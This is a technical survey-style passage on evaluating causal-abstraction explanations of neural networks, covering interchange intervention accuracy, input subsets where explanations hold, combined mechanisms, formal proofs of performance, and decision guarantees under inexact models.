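The experiment alone doesn't separate the effect of network size from that of the error's rarity, because longer sequences made the networks larger and the error rarer at the same time. A better test would keep ℓ fixed and enlarge the network. The conclusion is still well supported, because the calculation from rarity alone predicts the results, and the probability of drawing a failing case doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. A larger network could, however, have more rare failures to find.

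For most of the other systems in the benchmark, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an incorrect explanation. By the 3/p rule, 30 runs reliably reveal only errors that affect at least 10% of cases. Thirty was enough because the errors in the benchmark were common, so it may be too few to test an explanation whose errors might be rare.

### What certification leaves open

More runs make an estimate more precise, but they can't correct a poor choice of what to estimate. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity and identifying whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest, and claims to solve only the estimation problem.

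The site in the logic task that holds only o3 is an example. If we tested the false claim that it holds o5, 18,400 runs would narrow the IIA to between about 0.80 and 0.82, but we couldn't tell from that interval that o4 was missing.

A passing score can mislead in the same way. The variance-pruned network was certified after 64 runs at a swap probability of 0.1, but its IIA fell to 0.689 at a swap probability of 0.5. No number of further runs at 0.1 would reveal that drop.

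A poor metric can even allow a wrong explanation to be certified in as few runs as a perfect one. The explanation that triples a number where the real system doubles it, and then compensates in the next step, always gives the right output after a swap. The bettor would win every round, and the explanation would be certified in about 64 runs.

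## Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

An IIA of 0.81 could come from an explanation that fails occasionally on every kind of input, or from one that always works on some inputs and often fails on others. In the logic task, every failed swap at the site that holds only o3 involves two inputs with different values of o4, so the explanation holds when the two inputs have the same value of o4. Knowing this is more useful than knowing the average. Some researchers therefore look for the inputs on which an explanation is nearly exact.

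### The largest subset with no failures

Geiger, Lu and colleagues did this in 2021 for two networks that judge how one sentence relates to another. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The networks were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The proposed algorithm compares matching parts of the two sentences, such as their objects, and combines the results into a verdict. The researchers tested 13 versions of it, each with a single intermediate variable for the relation between one pair of matching parts.

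For each variable and each candidate site, they built a graph from the million swaps, with a point for each of the 1,000 examples and a line between two examples if the swap worked in both directions. A clique is a set of points that all have lines to one another. No swap fails within a clique, so the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on those examples. They measured partial success by the size of the largest clique.

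The largest clique had between 55 and 383 examples in BERT, depending on the variable, and never more than 25 in the LSTM. The 383-example clique was for the relation between the two object noun phrases. It contains 38% of the sample but only 15% of the ordered pairs, because 0.383² is 0.147. The researchers also varied which words feed into this variable, and no alternative gave a larger clique. The closest reached 372, so the comparison is weak evidence against that alternative.

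The largest clique can be small even when few swaps fail, if the failures are scattered across inputs. Suppose 99% of swaps work and the other 1% fail at random. The IIA would be 0.99, but the largest clique among 1,000 examples would have only about 220 of them, fewer than BERT's 383. A large clique therefore requires failures to be both fairly rare and concentrated on certain inputs.

Cliques can also be large for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation holds. In an earlier use of the method, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied sentence pairs that differ in one word. "The children are not holding plants" implies "the children are not holding flowers", but without "not" the implication is reversed. The proposed algorithm stores which of the two words is more general and reverses the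 result if the sentence contains "not". After about 7 million swaps at one site in BERT, a greedy search found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples with no failures. If swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

That rules out luck, but a site with no effect on the output could also produce a large clique. The stored variable has two values, each shared by half of the 2,678 examples, and a swap between two examples with the same value should leave the output unchanged. A site with no effect would pass every such swap and produce a clique of 1,339 examples, provided that BERT answered them all correctly. Geiger and colleagues addressed this by noting that each of their four subsets has many pairs for which the swap did change BERT's answer. The 2021 method counted a clique only if it had at least one swap that should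 change the output, which excludes cliques from sites with no effect.

### Giving each input its own algorithm

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) argue in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the clique measure is too rigid, because it counts a single failed swap as total failure. They also want to describe the inputs outside the clique. They therefore combine several algorithms into one causal model, in which the input determines which algorithm applies.

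Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2-small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. At any given layer, the network might be in one of five states: it has added nothing yet, it has added one of the three possible pairs, or it already has the total. They wrote algorithms for these states and used DAS to look for each algorithm's intermediate variable in each layer.

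Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. None of the partial sums fitted the layers in between exactly. X + Y fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use Z when it reaches Y.

A combined model might describe the network as adding X and Y first when X is at most 3, adding Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and adding all three at once when X is larger. On each input, the variables of the algorithms that don't apply have no value.

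One of the available algorithms is trivial. Its only intermediate variable is the total, so it makes no claim about how the network gets there, and its IIA was 100% in every layer. Assigning all the inputs to it would give a perfect score and explain nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Strength is the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm, and faithfulness is the IIA on those inputs. A researcher sets a minimum IIA and then tries to make the strength as high as possible:

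1. For each algorithm, score every pair of inputs as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the swaps work.
2. Sort the inputs by how well they do with the others, and add them to a set one by one while the set's average stays above the minimum.
3. Keep the algorithm with the largest set, remove those inputs and repeat with the rest.
4. Assign any leftover inputs to the trivial algorithm.

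They tried minimums of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 on layer 7 of the adding network. At 0.9 and above, combinations of algorithms covered more of the 1,000 inputs than any single algorithm did, but at 0.8 they had no advantage.

The other task was to evaluate formulas such as NOT (NOT X AND Y), in which each NOT is optional and AND can be replaced by OR. There are 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, with a minimum IIA of 1, no single algorithm covered more than 50% of the inputs. One combination of two algorithms covered 75%, and another covered 88%.

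The rise from 50% to 75% is less impressive because we would also see it at a site with no effect. X is true in half of the inputs, and swapping X between two of those should change nothing, so such a site would cover 50% of the inputs with an IIA of 1. Half of the remaining inputs have the same value of X′, which is X after its optional NOT. An algorithm with X′ as its variable would cover those in the same way, for a total of 75%.

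The swaps probably had some effect. With a minimum IIA of 0.8, every single algorithm covered all 64 inputs, while a site with no effect would have an IIA of about 0.75 for variables like X and X′. But the difference is small. The adding task is a stronger test because its outputs vary more. Only 100 of its 1,000 inputs share a given value of X, so a site with no effect would cover 10%.

The combined scores also leave out swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms. If one algorithm covers 50% of the inputs and another covers 25%, the score includes 0.5² + 0.25² ≈ 31% of all ordered pairs, compared with 25% for the first algorithm alone. Adding the second algorithm therefore raises strength by half but the share of pairs included by only a quarter.

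### Several mechanisms on one input

Some networks use more than one mechanism for the same input, so assigning each input to a single algorithm would be wrong. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found this in *Mixing Mechanisms*, a study of how language models answer questions about lists, such as a list of people and what each person loves.

Earlier research suggested that models look up the answer by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model carries forward the name in the question and finds the item paired with it. In the reflexive mechanism, it carries forward a pointer to the answer itself.

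They designed swaps for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one example, the base list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source list pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The swap copies the activation at the last word of the source prompt into the base run.

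| What the copied activation carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the answer (second in the list) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The third result could also mean that the activation already holds the word "pie". To check, they used source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the base list. The model didn't answer "cod" when they swapped the activation at the usual layer, but it did when they swapped it one layer later. So the earlier layer seems to hold a pointer, which can't work if the word it points to is missing from the list.

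With 20 entries in the list, position almost fully determined the answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for the first and last entries. For entries in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were entries close to the predicted position, so the model seemed to locate the entry only approximately.

The researchers then combined the three mechanisms. In their model, entry i in the list gets the score

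Y_i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and the curve is wider when i_P is near the middle of the list. Each term in square brackets is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref depend on the entry. The model turns the scores into probabilities, and the researchers fitted the weights and the width of the curve to the results of swaps.

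The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, calculated as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (base-2 logarithms, no square root), so 1 is a perfect match. Each entry had three items, and the columns show which one the question asked for.

| Model | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
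| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every entry | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The lexical mechanism matters most for the last item and the reflexive mechanism for the first. This is consistent with how language models process text, from left to right. The first item in an entry comes before the others, so its activation can't include information about them, and it has to be retrieved another way.

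Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize the improvement in average similarity from 0.44 for exact position to 0.95. More than half of that improvement comes from letting the position be imprecise, which alone raises the average to 0.76. The other two mechanisms add the remaining 0.19. Giving every entry the same probability already scores 0.50, so a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that the model predicts 95% of answers.

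The similarity compares averages over 150 swaps for each combination of positions. If the network answered "jam" in half of those swaps and "ale" in the rest, a model that always gave each a probability of one half would get a perfect score without predicting the answer to any particular swap. The result is good evidence about how often each mechanism determines the answer, but it doesn't show on which inputs each one does.

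A high score for a combined explanation is also weak evidence for each mechanism in it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) fits a mixture of three mechanisms to how language models choose pronouns, with similarities between 0.915 and 0.995. Removing one of the three, group binding, left the similarity unchanged or improved it for several models, by 0.022 for OLMo-13B. Reporting the score with each mechanism removed in turn, as both papers do, reveals mechanisms that contribute nothing.

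### Sorting inputs into buckets

Both kinds of combined model require researchers to think of the candidate mechanisms first. Li and colleagues start with a single imperfect explanation and use its failures to work out what is missing. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate site for a variable, with DAS or by swapping whole activations.
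3. Draw the same kind of graph as in 2021, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs have a line between them. Li and colleagues call these groups buckets.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The 98% threshold prevents a few failures from breaking up a large group. No known method finds the largest such group quickly in every graph, so the procedure uses a greedy search. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected. The search keeps the largest group it finds, removes those inputs and starts again. Any inputs left at the end go into a last bucket.

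In the logic task, they tested the site where o5 had an IIA of about 0.78. The search separated the inputs almost entirely by the value of o4, although o4 was not part of the hypothesis. This suggested that o5 depends on o4 and o3. They then tested o4 as the new hypothesis at an earlier site and found a bucket in which o1 was always false. They concluded from the two rounds that the network combines o1 and o2 into o4, and then o4 and o3 into o5, instead of computing (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3).

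The list experiment was also repeated on Gemma-2-2B, with ten entries that each named a person, a container and a liquid. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position alone. Swaps worked in both directions for 24% of pairs among 512 prompts. The IIA could therefore be anything from 24% to 62%, depending on how many of the other pairs had a swap that worked in one direction.

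The well-explained bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three entries and the last one, while the other bucket had questions about the six in between. When Li and colleagues applied this split as a rule to new prompts, the IIA was 90% among prompts about those four positions. They also trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The new prompts that this classifier picked out had an IIA of 98%.

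The third experiment examined the site in Llama-3.1-8B where the IIA for the language spoken in a city was only 14.3%. Swaps worked in both directions for about 10% of pairs. The search found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a mixed bucket with a very low IIA.

### Groups in which a swap should change nothing

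The 98% figures from Gemma and Llama are not equally good evidence. If every city in a bucket has the same language, such as English, swapping one city's language for another's should leave the answer unchanged, so a site with no effect would have an IIA of 100%.

Swaps that have no effect could also produce the same buckets. They would work exactly when two cities share a language, so the search would pick out the most common language first and then the next most common. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking, a fifth were Spanish-speaking and the rest were split among many languages, swaps would work for about 10% of pairs, which is the share Li and colleagues found. The results would therefore look much the same if the site kept no information about languages, though Li and colleagues conclude that it keeps some coarse information. Swaps between English-speaking and Spanish-speaking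 cities would be a better test.

The Gemma result doesn't have this problem. If the four positions in the simple rule are equally common, three quarters of random pairs involve two different positions, and the swap should change the answer in all of them, so a site with no effect would have an IIA of about 25%. The rule achieved 90%.

The logic task has one bucket of each kind:

| Bucket | Value of o5 | Swaps that should change the output | IIA of a site with no effect |
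|---|---|---|---|
| o4 is false | Same as o3 | 50% | 50% |
| o4 is true | Always true | None | 100% |

Li and colleagues describe the explanation as faithful within each bucket, but only the results from the bucket where o4 is false support this. The same problem comes up when they test o4 at the earlier site. If o1 is always false in a bucket, so is o4, and swapping o4 between inputs in that bucket should never change the output.

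The inputs missing from that bucket are better evidence about the site than the high IIA inside it. A site with no effect would pass every swap between inputs with o4 false, including those where o1 is true and o2 is false. The search left those inputs out, which suggests that the site responds to o1. A separate search with DAS also located o1 there.

The 2021 rule would exclude groups with no output-changing swaps, but one such swap would be enough to keep a group of hundreds of examples. A separate IIA for the output-changing swaps in each group would be more informative.

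### Groups chosen after seeing the results

Any explanation looks better on inputs chosen because it succeeds on them. The search accepts a group only if swaps work for at least 98% of its pairs, so the method guarantees an IIA of about 98% inside the group. The findings are therefore the size of the group and what its members have in common.

If 24% of the pairs among 512 inputs had working swaps, and those pairs were scattered at random, the largest group would have only 7 or 8 inputs. A group of hundreds must therefore reflect a real pattern, though it may be an uninteresting one, such as a shared language.

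The classifier addresses the selection problem more directly because researchers can run swaps on inputs that weren't used to form the groups, so the 90% and 98% for Gemma are more convincing than the figures for the original buckets. For Llama, Li and colleagues report that the classifier assigned 90% of new cities to the right bucket. This shows that the model's activations contain information about a city's language, but not that the swapped part of the activation contains it.

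The two Gemma classifiers also differ in how useful they are to a person. Anyone can apply the rule "the first three entries and the last one" before running the model, and it gives a reason to look for another mechanism in the middle of the list. The classifier with the higher score needs the model's activations to decide whether the explanation applies. It could flag a prompt on which the explanation is unreliable, but it doesn't simply describe when that happens.

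New prompts from the same template don't test whether the boundary stays in the same place on other kinds of prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the entries of a list. Gemma-2-2B's behavior was stable at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. A rule that the explanation holds for the first three entries would probably fail with that much filler, even though it worked on new prompts without filler.

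Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a task and a candidate explanation to start from, and that they mostly tested explanations with a single variable. When an explanation has several variables, each with its own errors, there may be too few inputs on which all of them work at once to form a large group.

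## What a score guarantees about new inputs and decisions

People usually want to use an explanation on inputs and interventions that nobody has tested. How well a good score predicts the explanation's accuracy on these new cases depends on how they differ from the tested ones.

### From tested cases to new ones

The bounds in this part are short derivations, not results from a particular paper. They assume that the mean error in testing, ε, is known without sampling uncertainty.

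If new cases come from the same distribution as the tests, the probability of an error of β or more is still at most ε/β.

If the distribution changes, the mean error can change too. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in testing, Q(x) its probability in use, and e(x) the error on it. Suppose that no case is more than W times as likely in use as in testing. Then

new mean error = Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ Σ W × P(x) e(x) = Wε

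A mean error of 2% can therefore rise to 40% when W is 20, but only if all the failures are among the cases that became 20 times as likely.

This happens in the logic task, at the site that holds only o3. The claim that this site holds o5 has a mean error of 3/16 on independent pairs, and it fails only on pairs whose inputs differ in o4. Such pairs make up 37.5% of all pairs, so if only these were used, W would be 1/0.375 = 2.67 and the bound would be 2.67 × 3/16 = 0.5, equal to the true error. If only pairs with the same o4 were used, the bound would be 0.3 and the true error would be 0.

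W can be enormous when an intervention involves many parts. For Asiaee's variance-pruned network with 256 units, disagreement rose from 1% to 31% when the swap probability went from 0.1 to 0.5. That change makes the trial that swaps every unit 5^256 times as likely, so W is 5^256 and the bound is useless. Even raising the swap probability from 0.1 to 0.11 gives a W of about 40 billion.

A different bound works better for small changes like this one. If errors are between 0 and 1, the mean error can't rise by more than the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same group of cases. For swap probabilities of 0.1 and 0.11, this distance is about 0.21, so the disagreement can't exceed about 22%.

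Neither bound helps with cases that testing never included. For those, P(x) is zero, so no finite W exists and the error could be anything. If such cases make up a share δ of the cases met in use, and no error is larger than 1, the mean error is at most Wε + δ, where W covers only the other cases. The robust error of Felekis and colleagues allows for changed environments, but only within a radius chosen beforehand.

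### When several explanations fit every observation

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the untested cases matter a great deal. Each image has three handwritten digits in red or green ink. If the first digit is small (below 5), it selects the second digit; otherwise it selects the third. The network must determine whether the selected digit is large. In the images available for observation, large digits are always red and small ones are always green, so a network that reads color gives the same answers on them as one that reads shape.

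The researchers audited 50 networks, using 50 images for each. Every network had a single binary unit for each digit, so the alignment was clear, but ordinary images did not show what switched each unit on. A unit could respond to shape, to color, only to both together, or to either. With four possibilities for each of three digits, there were 64 candidate explanations.

Accuracy on new images of the same kind didn't help to choose among the candidate explanations. Accuracy was at least 97.6% in all 40 networks that one of the candidates could describe, and it was highest, at 100%, in the networks that had learned to read color. For those networks, the intended explanation (that they read shape) mispredicted 52% of the interventions that changed the size or color of one or two digits.

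More observations of the same kind wouldn't have helped either. If two candidates fit all the observations but disagree on a fraction d of interventions, any prediction based only on observations must be wrong on at least d/2 of the interventions for one of the candidates. In this task, that minimum was 36%.

Their procedure uses interventions to eliminate candidates:

1. Keep every candidate that fits the observations.
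2. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which two remaining candidates disagree.
3. Run it on the network and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong answer.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention.

If a correct candidate was in the original set, it is never discarded, so all the candidates left at the end predict the network correctly on every permitted intervention, including those nobody ran. They may still differ on larger interventions.

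Changing at most two of an image's six properties (the size and color of each digit) gave 21 possible interventions, and the procedure never needed more than six of them. Across several versions of the procedure, the final predictions were right in all 53,496 runs that had a correct candidate in the set. In another experiment, with continuous ink colors, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 out of about 212 interventions and guaranteed the network's output probability to within 0.05.

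Each guarantee covers changes to one image, so extending it to other images still requires a statistical argument. The guarantee also requires at least one candidate to be correct. In ten of the 50 networks, the output was computed through a separate pathway that bypassed the unit for the first digit. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit directly, none of the 64 candidates was correct. The remaining candidates still agreed at the end of every run, and every guarantee for changes of up to two variables was false. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about the unit, so no disagreement led the procedure to test it. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 93% of these false guarantees, so some random tests are worth running even after all the candidates agree.

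### Proofs that cover every input

Another way to cover untested inputs is to prove something about the network from its weights. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, but this takes far too much computation for most networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* how an explanation of the network can shorten the proof.

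They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. Each network has one attention head, which pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

The head's output is a weighted average, so the effect of a mixture of numbers lies between the effects of simpler inputs. For example, the network must be right on the input 12, 47, 30, 5 if it is right on all the inputs that end in 5, have 47 as their largest number and contain at most one of 12 and 30. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. To avoid tracking the order of the numbers before the last, it assumes the worst order, which makes the guarantee weaker.

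An even shorter proof uses the fact that numbers well below the largest get little attention. It assumes the worst case for all of them at once instead of checking each one.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2 million | 0.702 |
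| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 0.349 |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is 0 or 10. The total is always 0. But if we take the worst case for each part separately, the first adds 0 and the second subtracts 10, giving a total of −10, which would require y to be 0 and 10 at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before taking the worst cases.

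Anything the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee, because the proof has to assume the omitted part has the worst possible effect. In these networks, one simple pattern explains most of the attention scores, and it is about 620 times as large as the next one. Proofs that keep only this pattern generally gave better guarantees for networks in which it was more dominant. But simplifying each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately made the guarantee trivial, because the worst-case combined error from the small leftovers was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

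Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, a single run is enough to check the idealized network. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones, and counts the real network as correct on an input if the idealized network's margin is larger than this bound.

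The proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, although the networks' true accuracy was about 100%. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that fitted the explanation, which implies that it was close to zero for the other 45. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. An older explanation of the same networks gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues found some of the differences between the two groups only by investigating why the proof had failed. Those failures revealed gaps in the explanation, but 91.7% is partly a result of sorting the networks afterward.

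Such a guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the proof is based on the network's real weights, though a wrong explanation can make the guarantee useless. Wu and colleagues' method also certifies individual inputs, and those certificates hold however often the inputs occur in use. A weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may allow for worse cases than necessary.

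Nobody has yet obtained a useful guarantee of this kind for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with one shared set of features. The error after each layer is at most

K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error in this layer)

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23.

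For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the resulting guarantees were informative for a single layer of the type the paper studies most closely, but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises because the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. On average, that feature accounted for 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. A training penalty raised this share to 80% but also increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%.

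### Choosing an action with an inexact model

People also use a high-level model to choose what to do, such as which of several internal changes to make to a network. Let h(a) be the predicted value of action a and v(a) its true value, and suppose that every prediction is within ε of the truth. Choosing the action with the highest prediction then loses at most 2ε, by another short derivation:

v(chosen) ≥ h(chosen) − ε ≥ h(best) − ε ≥ v(best) − 2ε

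The middle step holds because no action has a higher prediction than the chosen one. Suppose two actions succeed 75% and 70% of the time, and the model predicts 72% and 73%. Each prediction is off by 3 percentage points, and choosing the action with the higher prediction loses 5 points, which is within the limit of 6.

This guarantee needs a limit on the largest error. A small average error isn't enough, as these three actions show:

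| Action | Share of tests | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 49.5% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 1% | 10% | 90% |

The mean error is 0.8 percentage points, but the model's highest prediction is for C, the worst action, and choosing it loses 70 points. Always choosing C makes it 100 times as common as it was in testing, so the earlier bound Wε allows an error of 80 points, which is the error on C. Choosing the highest prediction also tends to select actions that the model overestimates, so a test that rarely includes some of the available actions is weak evidence that decisions based on the model will be good.

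If testing does include every action, the mean error puts some limit on the loss. The loss can't exceed the sum of the errors on the chosen and best actions, which is at most the mean error divided by the smallest share of tests that any action received. In the example, this limit is 0.8/0.01 = 80 points. If all three actions had been tested equally often, the mean error would have been about 27 points, which is high enough to be a clear warning.

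### Regret when one model informs another

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Cumulative regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a person has solved the problem in a detailed model and wants to use the result in a simpler one.

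They proved that the average reward of an action in the detailed model and that of its counterpart in the simple model differ by at most e + s. Here e is the abstraction error for the reward, and s is how much the translation itself changes the reward. Each is measured by Wasserstein distance, for the action where it is largest.

The best action can change even when the abstraction is exact (e = 0). Suppose action A always gives a medium result, while B gives a good result 40% of the time and a bad one otherwise. These probabilities are the same in both models. In the detailed model, bad, medium and good results are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, so A has the higher expected value, 0.5 against 0.4. In the simple model they are worth 0, 0.1 and 1, so B has the higher expected value, 0.4 against 0.1. The translation keeps the results in the same order, but s is 0.4.

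Zennaro and colleagues proved that the best action stays best if e + s is at most half the smallest gap between the best action and any worse one. In the example, half the gap is only 0.05. Someone who carries A over to the simple model and always chooses it loses 0.3 per round, or 300 after 1,000 rounds. UCB, a standard learning method, favors actions that could still turn out to be the best, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

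The researchers proved that copying UCB's whole sequence of choices from the detailed model makes the average regret per round fall to zero only if the best action is the same in both models. A third strategy carries over the estimated rewards, discards actions that are clearly worse and keeps learning. It did well in a simulated advertising problem, but the researchers left its regret guarantee as an open question.

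More often, the simple model takes little compute to run and the detailed one is what matters. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses the simple model to narrow down the choices. It proves that the best action in the detailed model has a counterpart in the simple model whose average reward is within 2(e + s) of the highest there. If e + s is 0.03 and the highest average is 0.80, every action whose counterpart is below 0.74 can be ruled out. UCB then chooses among the rest in the detailed model. The main part of the regret bound depends only on the actions that remain, so the method helps most when the simple model rules out many actions and takes little compute to run.

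In a test with two epidemic simulators, the task was to choose which community to lock down. The method had less regret than UCB alone when the cutoff was strict enough. But a strict cutoff carried little risk in this test, because the simple model's best choice contained the community that was actually best to lock down.

The guarantee also requires the cutoff to be 2(e + s), and Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that this value may be unknown. Both errors are maxima over all the actions in the detailed model, so measuring them directly would mean trying every one of those actions, which is the work the simple model was supposed to avoid.

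## How much error an explanation can bear before it misleads

Beckers and colleagues hold that high-level models in science are usually only approximate but still useful. In a climate study they cite, researchers learned a high-level model from detailed data on winds and sea temperatures. The model's predictions were informative, although they only approximated the actual outcomes. Geiger and colleagues take a similar view of neural networks, holding that researchers in practice need a graded notion of faithfulness.

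Unlike most explanations of networks, the ideal gas law has roughly known limits. Its error grows as a gas gets denser, so an engineer can tell in advance when to use something else. An IIA of 0.78 gives no similar guidance. Li and colleagues object that the score is little help in finding where an explanation holds, and that middling scores are especially hard to interpret. In their view, a near-perfect score may mean the explanation is already adequate, a score at chance level probably means the site is uninformative, and anything in between calls for more investigation.

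Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that even a high-scoring alignment doesn't guarantee that the network uses the proposed algorithm. They cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. They also cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any algorithm to any network.

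Sun and Toneva's own experiment compares six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort first, and the other two count. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each algorithm. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy which algorithm a network used. They compared the networks' internal activations using a score that is near 1 if two algorithms are indistinguishable and near 0 if they are easy to tell apart. Pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Mistaking one way of sorting for another is therefore a smaller error about the mechanism than mistaking counting for sorting, even if neither mistake affects the predicted answers.

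Both sides can be right, because they want to use explanations for different purposes. An explanation can be accurate enough to predict what a network will usually do and still be a poor basis for changing the network or guaranteeing that it will never do something.

### Two explanations that are both 95% accurate

Suppose a company has two networks, A and B, that decide on refund requests. Researchers propose the same explanation for both, that the network approves a request if the purchase was less than 30 days ago. In each network, they have found a part that seems to hold the yes-or-no answer to whether the purchase was that recent. For each network, the explanation correctly predicts 95% of ordinary decisions and 95% of decisions after interventions on that part.

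For network A, the failures are scattered, and nobody has found a pattern. For network B, the explanation fails on every request from a customer who paid by gift card (5% of requests) and on no others. Whenever the explanation fails, the network does the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

Both explanations predict ordinary decisions well enough, with about 50 mistakes each in the next 1,000 requests. Their error rates differ if the company submits each request five times in different words and takes the majority decision. A's error rate then falls to about 0.1%, if its failures are independent across wordings. B's stays at 5%, because rewording a request doesn't change how the customer paid. B's error rate also depends on the mix of requests, and would rise to 40% if 40% of requests involved gift cards after Christmas.

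**Editing a behavior.** Suppose the company wants to pause all refunds, so an engineer sets the internal value to "no" on every request. In both networks, 5% of requests still lead to a refund. That may be fine if the goal is to save money. But in network B, the edit's only effect on gift-card customers is to reverse some of the decisions on their requests, which is a serious problem if the company needs to treat customers equally.

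**Ruling a behavior out.** Neither explanation supports a promise that the network never refunds a purchase older than 30 days. Network A would approve about 50 of every 1,000 late requests. A customer who kept rewording a late request would have a 51% chance of success within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. Keeping the chance of any approval in 1,000 late requests below 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.005%, which means an accuracy of about 99.995% rather than 95%.

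If the company discovers the gift-card pattern, B's explanation becomes the more useful of the two:

| Use | A: scattered failures | B: pattern unknown | B: pattern known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary decisions | Yes, with 5% errors | Yes, while the mix of requests stays the same | Yes, with no errors if gift cards are excluded |
| Pause most refunds | Yes | Yes, but one group is unaffected | Yes, if a person handles gift cards |
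| Promise no late refunds | No | No | Only for other payment methods |

The last entry also requires good evidence that there are no other exceptions, which a sample of tests can't fully provide.

A tester who checks how customers paid can easily find the pattern. If 5% of requests involve gift cards and failures occur at random, the chance that five failures would all involve gift cards is about 3 in 10 million. Collecting five failures takes only about 100 tests. But a tester who records the date and price of each purchase, but not the payment method, could run thousands of tests without noticing the pattern.

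The input and the intervention determine a network's output, so a failure that looks random has a cause that nobody has identified. A customer who finds a wording that gets a late refund from network A can use it again and share it with others. It is therefore reasonable to assume that errors are random in ordinary use, but not when someone is looking for failures.

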